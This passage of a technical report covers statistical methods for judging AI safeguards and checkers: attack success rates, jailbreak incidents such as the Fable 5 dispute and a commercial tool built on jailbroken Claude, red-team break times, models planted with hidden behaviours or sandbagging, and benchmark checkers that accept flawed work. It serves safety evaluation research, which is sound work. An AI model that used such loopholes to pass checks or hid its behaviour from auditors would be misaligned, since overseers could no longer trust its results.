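The last row assumes that experts succeed in 0.5% of attempts, five times as often as volunteers. The last two rows treat attempts as independent.

Even when two campaigns share a definition of success, the judge may apply it unevenly. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. But it misses more harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second, so the measured success rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

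Franco's data show that changing the judge can reverse which of two attacks looks more effective. Franco used two adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, one of them on only part of the request set. According to the AI scorer that guided the attacks, the first succeeded on about 49% of its requests and the second on about 16%. Franco then had five other AI models review every apparent success and kept only those that at least four of them called harmful. The rates fell to 7.7% for the first attack and 8.5% for the second.

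None of this matters if the purpose is only to show that a guard can fail, because one confirmed success is enough. A mismatched comparison can also be useful when every difference favors the guard that did worse. If volunteers with little access break guard A completely while experts with full access fail against guard B on the same tasks, A is very probably weaker.

The best solution is to test guards together. The research organisation FAR.AI did this for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The test gives only a minimum cost for those two, since a more expensive attack might have worked.

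### What reports and incident counts measure

After release, developers collect reports from bounty hunters, outside researchers and their own monitoring. The number of reports depends on more than the strength of the guard:

*recorded incidents* ≈ *attempts* × *success rate* × *share of successes that someone notices and reports*.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a month, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success has a 5% chance of being reported. The guard fails ten times on average, but there is about a 61% chance that the developer records no incidents. That chance would be almost the same for a guard that fails half the time but faces only 20 attempts. A month with no recorded incidents could therefore mean that the guard is strong, that few people attacked it or that nobody reported the failures.

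False acceptances are especially easy to miss because the checker that blocks attacks is often also the means of detecting them. A blocked request leaves a record, but when an attacker fools the checker, the exchange looks like ordinary use. A later review of the logs can find some of the missed cases, but only if it uses signals that the attacker didn't also defeat. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed one researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, and that its wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is somewhat reassuring, but the review would have missed any failures that its methods couldn't detect.

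Attackers may also have reasons not to report the jailbreaks they find. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim who had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Someone who can sell access to a jailbreak has little reason to claim a bounty for it. Even friendly researchers don't always publish what they find. When one bypass of Fable 5 made headlines, the bounty operator 0DIN said it already had 11. 0DIN has a commercial interest in saying so, but anyone counting news stories would have missed the other bypasses.

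If a bounty pays only for successes, people tend to leave as the guard gets harder to break, so the number of reports falls partly because fewer people are looking. Anthropic began paying participants in its private Fable 5 bounty by the hour, partly to keep them engaged with a difficult task. A period with few reports is easier to interpret when developers also publish the hours of effort.

#### The Fable 5 dispute

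Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that testers had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

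The Amazon report didn't contradict that claim, because the method it described wasn't universal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models could do the same, so Anthropic classed it as a minor jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the severity as contested and notes that US officials had called the source a highly credible partner. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

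Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also flags more harmless requests. That rate is for a fixed attack, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block versions of the technique adapted to evade it.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. This is a reasonable way to decide which reports are urgent, but it makes ratings harder to compare over time. As other models improve, the same failure will get a lower rating, so the number of serious incidents could fall even if the guard fails just as often.

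### Can extra access and time make up for a small team?

A red team might have ten members, while a popular model has millions of users. Developers can reply that their testers have advantages outsiders lack. OpenAI, for example, gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) early versions of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so the testers could attack others separately.

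Small teams with such advantages can find failures quickly. The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With Fable 5, the institute needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete long task.

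Once a red team has broken a guard, the size of the team no longer matters. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK AISI had broken every system it tested, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. For guards like these, the time to the first success is more informative than whether the team succeeded. But these times need the same care as success rates. UK AISI warned against comparing its Fable 5 times with those from its tests of other safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

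The reply matters most when a small team finds nothing. Extra time and access help testers find flaws that require a lot of work or inside information. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 demonstration spent an average of 11 hours each, so few of them could have carried out an attack that takes 100 hours of connected work, which one professional could do in a month. A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning may learn in minutes what an outsider would have to infer from thousands of refusals.

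Access helps much less when the attack depends on an unusual idea or piece of knowledge. Suppose one person in 1,000 would think of a particular attack. Among 10,000 outsiders, somebody will almost certainly think of it, but a team of ten has only a 1% chance. Even if extra access made each tester 20 times as likely to think of it, the team's chance would be 18%. Adding people with different languages, professions and attack experience would probably help more than giving the same ten people another month.

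A developer also has to check that the testers had an advantage. In the Fable 5 bounty, they lacked the programming interface that ordinary customers can use. The results apply only to the version the testers attacked. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI broke them, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

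## Measuring the search with flaws planted on purpose

Testers can estimate a search's detection power, the probability that it finds a given kind of flaw if the flaw is there, by planting such flaws in copies of the checker and counting how many the search finds. Without that estimate, a developer can't tell how strong the evidence against such flaws is when a red team or a trained attacker finds none.

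### How much a null result should change a developer's mind

Suppose a checker either has a serious flaw or is acceptable. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one campaign reports a serious flaw in a flawed checker, and *q*₀ the probability that it reports one in an acceptable checker. If the checker is flawed, *n* independent campaigns all find nothing with probability (1 − *q*₁)^*n*. If it is acceptable, the probability is (1 − *q*₀)^*n*. By Bayes' rule, *n* null campaigns multiply the odds that the checker is flawed by the ratio of the two,

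((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))^*n*.

Kaur gives this formula for tests of language models, and it applies equally to checkers.

Suppose testers plant flaws in 20 copies of a checker and the search finds 18 of them. The best estimate of *q*₁ is 0.9, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as about 0.72. If the developer starts with even odds that the checker has such a flaw, and the search never raises a false alarm, two null campaigns multiply those odds by 0.28², or about 0.08, when *q*₁ is 0.72. That leaves about a 7% chance of a flaw, compared with 1% if *q*₁ is 0.9. The 7% is deliberately cautious; a Bayesian calculation that starts with all values of *q*₁ equally likely and averages over the remaining uncertainty gives about 2%.

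| Detection power (*q*₁) | Chance of a flaw after 1 null campaign | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.72 | 22% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.36 | 39% | 29% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 49% | 48% | 45% |

A developer who has never measured *q*₁ can't tell which row applies. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, which would suit this measurement, but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them.

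False alarms make a null result less informative. Kaur measures the evidence from one null campaign in bits,

κ = |log₂((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))|,

where each bit halves the odds of a flaw. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, one null campaign provides 3.17 bits, which divides the odds by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% and not 0.1%. But if *q*₀ is 0.85, even five null campaigns provide only 2.92 bits, because the search nearly always reports something whether or not the checker is acceptable. Testers can keep *q*₀ low by confirming each reported attack against ground truth and deciding in advance what counts as serious.

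The *n* in these formulas is the number of campaigns, not attempts. An expert who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. If *q*₁ is 0.9 for the whole campaign, a null result divides the odds by ten, but a developer who mistakenly counted 100 trials would divide them by 10^100. Under Kaur's standard, a new trial starts again with a different person or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

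### Why repeating a search may not help

Campaigns can miss the same flaws even when they share no information. Suppose a search always finds nine out of ten kinds of flaw and never finds the tenth. Its average detection power is 0.9, but once one campaign has found nothing, a second adds no evidence. If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the first campaign, it falls to about 9% afterward and stays there however often the developer repeats the search.

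In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much detection power varies between planted flaws, though in language models rather than checkers. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to admit it. In each run, an AI agent questioned a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right, and the agent made 16 fresh runs for each model with each set of tools.

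Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It recognised an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The average success rate for these two behaviours is 60%, and at that rate ten runs in a row would all fail about once in 10,000 cases. But if each behaviour keeps its own success rate from run to run, all ten runs fail 2.3% of the time on average across the two, over 200 times as often, and almost always on the harder behaviour. Testers should therefore calculate the chance that *n* campaigns all find nothing separately for each kind of flaw, then average the results.

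A different search can be more useful than a repeat. When the agent could also read conversations collected by another auditing program, it recognised the deferring models in 41 runs instead of 17. However, its score for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. These results don't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses.

### Planting mistakes in correct answers

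Most published work on AI checkers plants the mistake in an answer instead of in the checker. Software engineers call this mutation testing when they make small changes to a correct program to see whether its tests fail. Planting mistakes in answers measures how often the checker accepts them, and it can also reveal gaps that an attacker could use.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in the tests for SWE-bench Verified. A language model altered each project's real fix to introduce a subtle mistake, and three models voted on whether the result was still correct. When a wrong patch passed the tests, a model wrote a new test to reject it. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that coding agents had written and the original tests had accepted, including at least one on 251 of the 500 tasks. Simpler methods of writing extra tests had already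 exposed gaps on 198 tasks, and the planted mistakes raised the number to 251. The agents wrote the rejected patches while trying to solve the tasks, so these gaps let through natural mistakes as well as planted ones.

Stricter tests can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the project's own fix, and they corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks would reduce the totals to 206 tasks and 1,683 patches.

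A planted change doesn't always make an answer wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) altered correct solutions to 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 by cutting the solution script short or corrupting an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered results. The researchers checked those 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement. The other ten, on six tasks, were confirmed false acceptances. If all 89 rejected results were really wrong, the false-acceptance rate is 10 out of 99, or about 10%. Counting all 44 accepted results as false acceptances would give 33%.

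The same study found larger gaps in two other benchmarks. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the official checker gave full marks to a fix with one section missing. In τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the checkers for 33 of 146 tasks accepted at least one near-miss, such as a run with one required step left out, although they rejected an agent that did nothing. On those tasks, they caught an average of 53% of the near-misses.

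The choice of planted mistakes can decide the result. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs on two benchmarks for agents that operate software. The benchmarks' checkers accepted none of the 252 runs in which work was really missing or wrong. Abrich also edited runs so that they did the requested work but changed something else as well. When WorkArena's checker ran once, after the agent had submitted a form, it accepted all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. AppWorld's tests accepted 39 of 48 runs that repeated the last action. Abrich confirmed that in six of them the repeat had done something unwanted, such as sending a second payment request.

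Both checkers would have looked perfect to a tester who planted only omissions and wrong values. Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code and warns that the counts don't estimate how often the checkers fail in general.

An overall miss rate also depends on the mix of planted faults. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) describes a test of a benchmark's official checks for graphics-processor programs, using 7,384 planted faults that each produced a wrong result on at least one known input. The checks missed 16.9% of all the faults but 78.6% of those in numerical precision, because the checks are designed to tolerate small differences. A larger share of precision faults would have raised the overall miss rate.

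### Planting flaws in the checker

The likelihood ratio requires a different measurement, of how often a search finds a flaw in the checker. *VerifierBench* (2026) altered programs that grade AI agents by removing required checks or making a condition always accept, then looked for test cases on which the original and altered programs disagreed. The test cases detected all 1,410 alterations across 222 tasks. But the benchmark kept only tasks where the test cases detected every alteration, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the same method would do on a new checker.

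Zhang and colleagues also used an AI auditor that reads a checker's code and reports suspected defects. They tried it on one correct checker and one with a planted defect, and it was right both times. This is a sensible basic test, but with only one checker of each kind, the results are compatible at 95% confidence with a detection power as low as 5% and a false-alarm rate as high as 95%.

The auditor then reported 723 suspected defects in the checkers for 82 tasks from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 survived. The researchers tested 70 findings by running counterexamples, which confirmed 36 and refuted two. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive. Counting every report as a flaw would have greatly overstated the auditor's confirmed results.

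*Verify the Verifier* (2026) reports a larger measurement from chip design. An AI tool looked for 68 planted bugs without knowing where they were, and found 55 (81%). In all 13 misses, the tool's report focused on a contradiction that was already in the unmodified design. Known problems can therefore hide others, so testers should repair them or set them aside before measuring detection power.

### Networks small enough to check exactly

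For attacks that slightly change an image to fool a small classifier, researchers can sometimes calculate the true worst case, which is the smallest change that works. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) started from changes that a well-known attack had found and used an exact solver, Reluplex, to look for smaller ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the solver determines whether any change within a given size can fool the network, and the researchers reduce the size until it proves that none can. The difference between the attack's result and this minimum shows how far the attack fell short. But the solver ran out of time on some examples, and it is too slow for large networks.

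*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) introduced a much faster exact method. For one classifier of handwritten digits, it found a harmful change of at most 0.1 per pixel for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the rest, so no attacker limited to changes of that size can succeed on more than 4.38% of those images. Across the networks in the study, the exact method found more vulnerable images than a strong standard attack did, so some images on which the attack failed were still vulnerable.

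Attacks can do far worse when someone has deliberately hidden the flaw. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify one chosen variation of each of ten inputs, while resisting attacks everywhere else. Strong attacks, including one that restarted 1,000 times on each input, found no misclassified variation for 206 of the 260 inputs (79%), although each of those inputs had one. In two networks that the researchers examined closely, the misclassified regions were tiny. The attacks could change an input by up to 0.2 or 0.5, but changing a planted variation by less than 0.001, on average, made the network's answer correct again.

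Zhou and colleagues planted these flaws to test programs meant to prove a network safe, and three established tools wrongly certified some of the networks. Two of the tools relied on the same software library, which contained a false assumption about one type of layer. A 2023 version of the third, Marabou, certified 19 of 20 inputs to the transformer networks despite the planted flaws. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of the benchmark. A tool that certifies any case in that version probably has a bug.

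These comparisons cover small networks and tightly limited changes. Nobody can calculate the true worst case for a large model that judges free text, so its developers have to rely on planted flaws and on flaws that other searches find.

### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

The main objection to this method is that people plant flaws they can imagine, and testers are likely to look for the same ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually in ordinary training.

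In their results, the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been given the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had been given the stronger kind. Starting from even odds and ignoring false alarms, the chance of a hidden behaviour after two campaigns that found nothing would be 19% at the first rate and 38% at the second.

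Searches for natural flaws can also miss many of them. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), which plants flaws in a checker's own code, cites a study of tools that look for security holes in programs without running them. The best of these tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real programs.

Suppose natural flaws are half as easy to find as the planted ones in the earlier example, so that *q*₁ is 0.36 instead of 0.72. After two campaigns that find nothing, there is still a 29% chance of a flaw, and it takes six such campaigns to bring the chance below 7%. But the planted flaws in SoundnessBench were probably much harder to find than most natural ones, because the researchers had trained the networks to hide them from the same type of attack.

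#### Blind planting

Testers can reduce the bias by having someone else plant the flaws and by mixing in clean copies, without telling the searchers which copies are clean. The clean copies also give an estimate of *q*₀. Blinding matters for AI attackers too, because a model that recognised a planted flaw as a test might report it and still hold back on a real one.

Blind tests with human searchers are hard to repeat. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes one in which a team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. The test had only one searching team, which couldn't start afresh once it knew the answers, so the researchers could not estimate a detection rate. Some methods looked promising when the researchers tried them afterwards, but they warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in the blind test. Sheshadri and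 colleagues describe an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but even that result is compatible with a true detection rate of 25%. An AI searcher can start again with no memory of the last run, which makes larger samples practical.

#### Varied difficulty

Testers can also plant flaws of several kinds and levels of difficulty, and report how often the search finds each. A developer worried about one kind of flaw should then use the rate for that kind, not the average. Abrich proposes planting loopholes in copies of checkers that an AI searcher has not seen. Three groups of AppWorld tasks, whose tests already reject a harmful repeated action, could serve as clean controls. Developers who improve the search by practising on some planted flaws need to measure it on others.

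#### Flaws that someone finds later

Natural flaws found after a search ends provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's skill at planting flaws. Before SWE-ABS, a method called UTBoost searched the tests for the same 500 tasks and found gaps in the tests for ten of them. If the 251 gaps that Yu and colleagues reported are real, UTBoost's detection power was at most 4%. Leaving out the 53 tasks whose new tests needed correction raises that limit only to 5%.

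UTBoost's null results were therefore almost no evidence that a task had no gap, though nobody could have known this from UTBoost's own results. Of the 490 tasks on which it had found no gap, at least 241 (49%) had one, compared with about 50% of all the tasks.

Even this check tends to overestimate detection power, because it leaves out flaws that every search has missed. Its results also come late, when developers may already be using a different search. They can test the current search by running it on restored old versions of a checker with flaws that are now public. But an AI searcher's training data may include descriptions of those flaws, so flaws that became public after its training ended are the most useful.

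## How software and biometric security estimate undiscovered weaknesses

Besides planting flaws, software testers estimate what a search has missed by looking at how often it finds the same things again. If nearly everything it finds has appeared before, that search probably has little left to find. Testers in other areas of computer security measure how much effort an attack takes, and biometric testers measure how often each kind of fake gets through.

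### Fuzzing and the species analogy

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. When a fuzzer finds no crashes, the tester has to decide whether it has run long enough. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer was part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience.

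*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to software testing. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest will catch some species many times and others only once, and will miss many altogether. In the analogy, each input is an insect, and what the program does with that input is its species. A species might be defined by the path taken through the code and whether the program crashed.

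The method's main formula is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains. Suppose a tester has run *n* independent inputs, and *f*₁ species have appeared exactly once. Set aside one of the inputs at random. Its species is missing from all the others only if it is one of those *f*₁, so the chance that this input shows something the others don't is *f*₁/*n*. The next input is in almost the same position, since it comes from the same source, which gives

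chance that the next input shows something new ≈ *f*₁/*n*.

This can be shown algebraically. If species *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance that *n* inputs miss it and the next one shows it is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*. The expected value of *f*₁/*n* is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n*−1) over all species. Each term in this sum differs from the corresponding chance only by a factor of 1 − *pᵢ*, which is close to 1 for a rare species. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

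If four species have appeared exactly once in 10,000 inputs, the estimated rate of new species is 0.04%, or one per 2,500 inputs. Four is a small count, so chance variation would give a range of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. A guarantee that holds for any distribution of species is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes such a bound, which at 95% confidence has an error margin of about five percentage points after 10,000 inputs. Reducing that margin to 0.04 points would take about 160 million inputs.

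Better formulas than Good-Turing reduce the error only a little. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to search for them. The ones it found had about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

### What the estimate adds to a clean test

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them just once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore seven in a million, or one new path every minute and a half at the fuzzer's speed. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had been found just once, and the estimate had fallen below one in a million.

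None of the 63.6 million inputs crashed the program. A first crash would count as a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance of a crash. If the inputs are independent, the rule of three gives a tighter bound of about five in 100 million, roughly 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure.

Good-Turing is more useful when a search has already found failures. A developer who has repaired every kind of failure found so far can't count the old results as a clean test, but the formula can still estimate how often the same search would find an unrepaired kind, as long as the repairs work and don't create new flaws.

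The estimate based on singletons (species seen exactly once) is zero when every observed species has appeared at least twice, but no finite search can justify an estimate of zero. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) sets the singleton count to one in such cases.

### How well the estimates performed

Ecologists also estimate the total number of species, including those nobody has seen, as

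*S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number of species seen so far and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For the JPEG library, this gave about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the second estimate was already too low.

Böhme then tested six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours each. For four of them, the estimated total was on average within 10% of its final value after 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. The final value was itself an estimate made at 100 hours, so these results show that the estimates stabilized but don't show whether they were accurate. On a library for reading XML files, the average number of paths found rose from about 7,700 at 100 hours to 10,800 at 800 hours.

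The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high when one input reveals many new things at once. In an invented example from Lee and Böhme, the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used part of a program and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021, so *f*₁/*n* is about 10, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one piece seen exactly once. Only three of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 3%.

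On eight real programs, this correction cut the typical error to about a fifth of Good-Turing's. Lee and Böhme also tried it on four programs with bugs that fuzzing could find within a day. The corrected estimate was still about 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding a new bug, because most new behaviour isn't a bug. Good-Turing's estimate was about 125 to 3,600 times the actual chance.

### When the search learns

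These formulas assume that the chance of finding each species stays the same throughout the search. Many fuzzers break this assumption by design. They save any input that reaches new code and change it to make further inputs, so each discovery makes related discoveries more likely.

Some file formats, for example, begin with a fixed code. Until the fuzzer produces that code, the program rejects every file immediately, and the search seems to have little left to find. In the JPEG experiment, the number of paths was levelling off at about 3,000 just before six hours, then surged.

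Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators substantially understate the risk in greybox fuzzing. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer. The researchers proposed two types of correction. One uses only the data collected since the fuzzer last saved a new input, and the other makes a separate estimate for each saved input and combines them.

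Lee and Böhme later compared the two on eight programs. The correction that used only recent data gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The other's estimates were typically about 70 times too high, or about 33 times after allowing for linked discoveries. A developer who waits for a high estimate to fall far enough before stopping will waste some testing time, but trusting the low estimate may lead them to release a program with serious flaws.

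People and trained attackers usually learn much more from each success than a fuzzer does. When applied to a red team's results, the basic formula is therefore likely to underestimate how often the team would find something new if it continued.

### What would count as a species of attack?

To use these methods on an AI checker, a developer has to decide when two successful attacks are of the same kind. Even biologists find similar judgments about species hard. Böhme cites a study in which experts correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee only 60% of the time.

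The choice can determine the answer. Suppose 10,000 independent attempts produce 50 false acceptances.

| Attacks count as the same kind if they | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds in a new way |
|---|---|---|
| Use exactly the same words | 50 | 0.50% |
| Stop working after the same repair | 4 | 0.04% |
| Concern the same broad topic | 0 | 0% |

Grouping attacks by exact words counts every small rewording as a new discovery, while grouping them by topic hides real differences. Grouping them by the repair that stops them is probably the most useful, because the estimate then describes the risk that remains after the developer has fixed everything found so far. But the developer must make and test the repairs before counting. When Li and colleagues trained a judge to reject strings found with one family of models, it still accepted strings found with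 other families, so the two sets of strings would count as different kinds even though they look similar.

Studies of AI failures have begun to count the different kinds, but don't appear to have used those counts to estimate what a red team has missed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how quickly a search finds distinct vulnerabilities, how many of six threat categories they cover and how far they differ from known attacks. None of its six measures records how many kinds appeared only once. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of distinct ways a language model fails within one field grows only logarithmically with the number of failures observed. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested this by counting the kinds in progressively larger samples.

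The closest use in AI concerns knowledge rather than weaknesses. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a smoothed version of Good-Turing to a language model's answers to estimate how much of the model's knowledge has not yet appeared in them.

#### Why the estimate covers only similar attackers

Even at an estimated 0.04% per attempt, an attacker who searched in the same way would have about a 33% chance of finding a new kind of attack within 1,000 attempts. A more efficient attacker could have a much higher chance, because *f*₁/*n* measures only how often the tester's own search finds something new. Böhme limits the claim to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's.

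An attacker also doesn't need to be more efficient overall to find flaws that the estimate doesn't cover. Böhme gives the example of a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find it, however long it runs. Similarly, a red team that writes only in English might keep finding the same few attacks, and its estimate would fall towards zero even if a simple attack in another language worked every time.

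The tester also has to recognise a failure, which is easy for a crash but much harder for a persuasive wrong proof.

### Comparing two teams' discoveries

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Since 1992, software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a security version in which one team looks for vulnerabilities but leaves them unfixed, and a second team then searches the same code.

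Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there must be 20 in total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a good deal. If the teams had found five flaws in common, the estimate would have been 24 in total and seven unfound. With seven in common, it would have been about 17 in total and two unfound.

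The calculation assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first team found it. Teams that share methods violate this assumption because they tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. Suppose a checker has 40 flaws. Each team has a 50% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each team finds 12 flaws, and about five of these are found by both, which gives an estimate of about 28. If neither team could find any of the hard flaws, the estimate would be about 20, and the teams' results would give no sign of the other 20.

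Teams with very different specialities can instead make the estimate too high. If the teams in the original example had only two flaws in common, the formula would give a total of 60, even if the overlap was small only because one team tested code and the other tested conversations.

Researchers have tried to correct for these effects. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) drops the assumption that inspectors work independently. But such corrections require some information about how the searches are related, and they can't account for flaws that every searcher is certain to miss. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted that few studies had compared the predictions with the number of defects that actually remained.

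AI searchers can also miss the same weaknesses as each other. Rajan did three fresh runs of one model against software tests. Each run beat 28 or 29 tasks, and together they beat 35. If every beatable task were equally easy for the model, these figures would imply that less than one beatable task remained. Tasks that the model could beat only occasionally would make that estimate too low. Since all three runs used the same model, their overlap provides no information about tasks that only a different attacker could beat.

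A developer could get a more useful comparison from two teams with different training, tools and languages. The teams would have to work separately and report every successful attack, including those the other team had already found. Bounties often discourage duplicate reports by paying only the first person to report each flaw.

### Measuring security by effort

Engineers often describe a machine's reliability by the average time until it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues argued in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993) that security measures should use attackers' effort instead of time, because a system that nobody attacks can go for years without a breach. They proposed measures such as the average effort to the next breach and the chance that a system withstands a given amount of effort.

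If each hour of work has the same chance of success, and a breach takes *m* hours on average, a system withstands *h* hours with probability

*e*^(−*h*/*m*).

Anthropic's first bounty ended without a universal jailbreak after more than 3,000 hours. Under this model, the 95% lower bound on *m* is about 1,000 hours. If *m* were 1,000 hours, one person working for a weekend would be unlikely to find a universal jailbreak, but 1,000 people who each spent ten hours would almost certainly find one between them.

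Effort is harder to measure than time because an expert's hour differs from a beginner's, and some attacks also need money or special equipment. Hours are difficult to count too. Anthropic's researchers estimated the bounty total by counting the periods in which participants were sending queries, then calibrated the estimate against participants' own reports, which may have been too high. If the true total was 2,000 hours, the lower bound falls to about 670.

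The chance of success per hour also changes as attackers work. In *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997), Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson studied student attackers and divided an attack into a learning phase, a phase of standard attacks and a phase in which attackers have to invent new ones. The times between breaches in the standard phase fitted the constant-rate model. Jonsson and Olovsson expected breaches to be much less common in the other two phases.

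If attacks on an AI guard followed a similar pattern, the average effort would be misleading. Attackers might quickly use up the published jailbreaks and then spend hundreds of hours looking for a new idea. Once one of them posted it online, everyone else would need only a few minutes.

### Attack-potential levels

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, combines the kinds of effort an attack takes into one score. Under the method for version 3.1, evaluators give an attack points for five factors. The table applies this method to two imagined attacks on an AI guard.

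| Factor | Range of points | An expert finds a new jailbreak in two weeks | A beginner copies it from a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 2 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (none) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | 3 | 0 |
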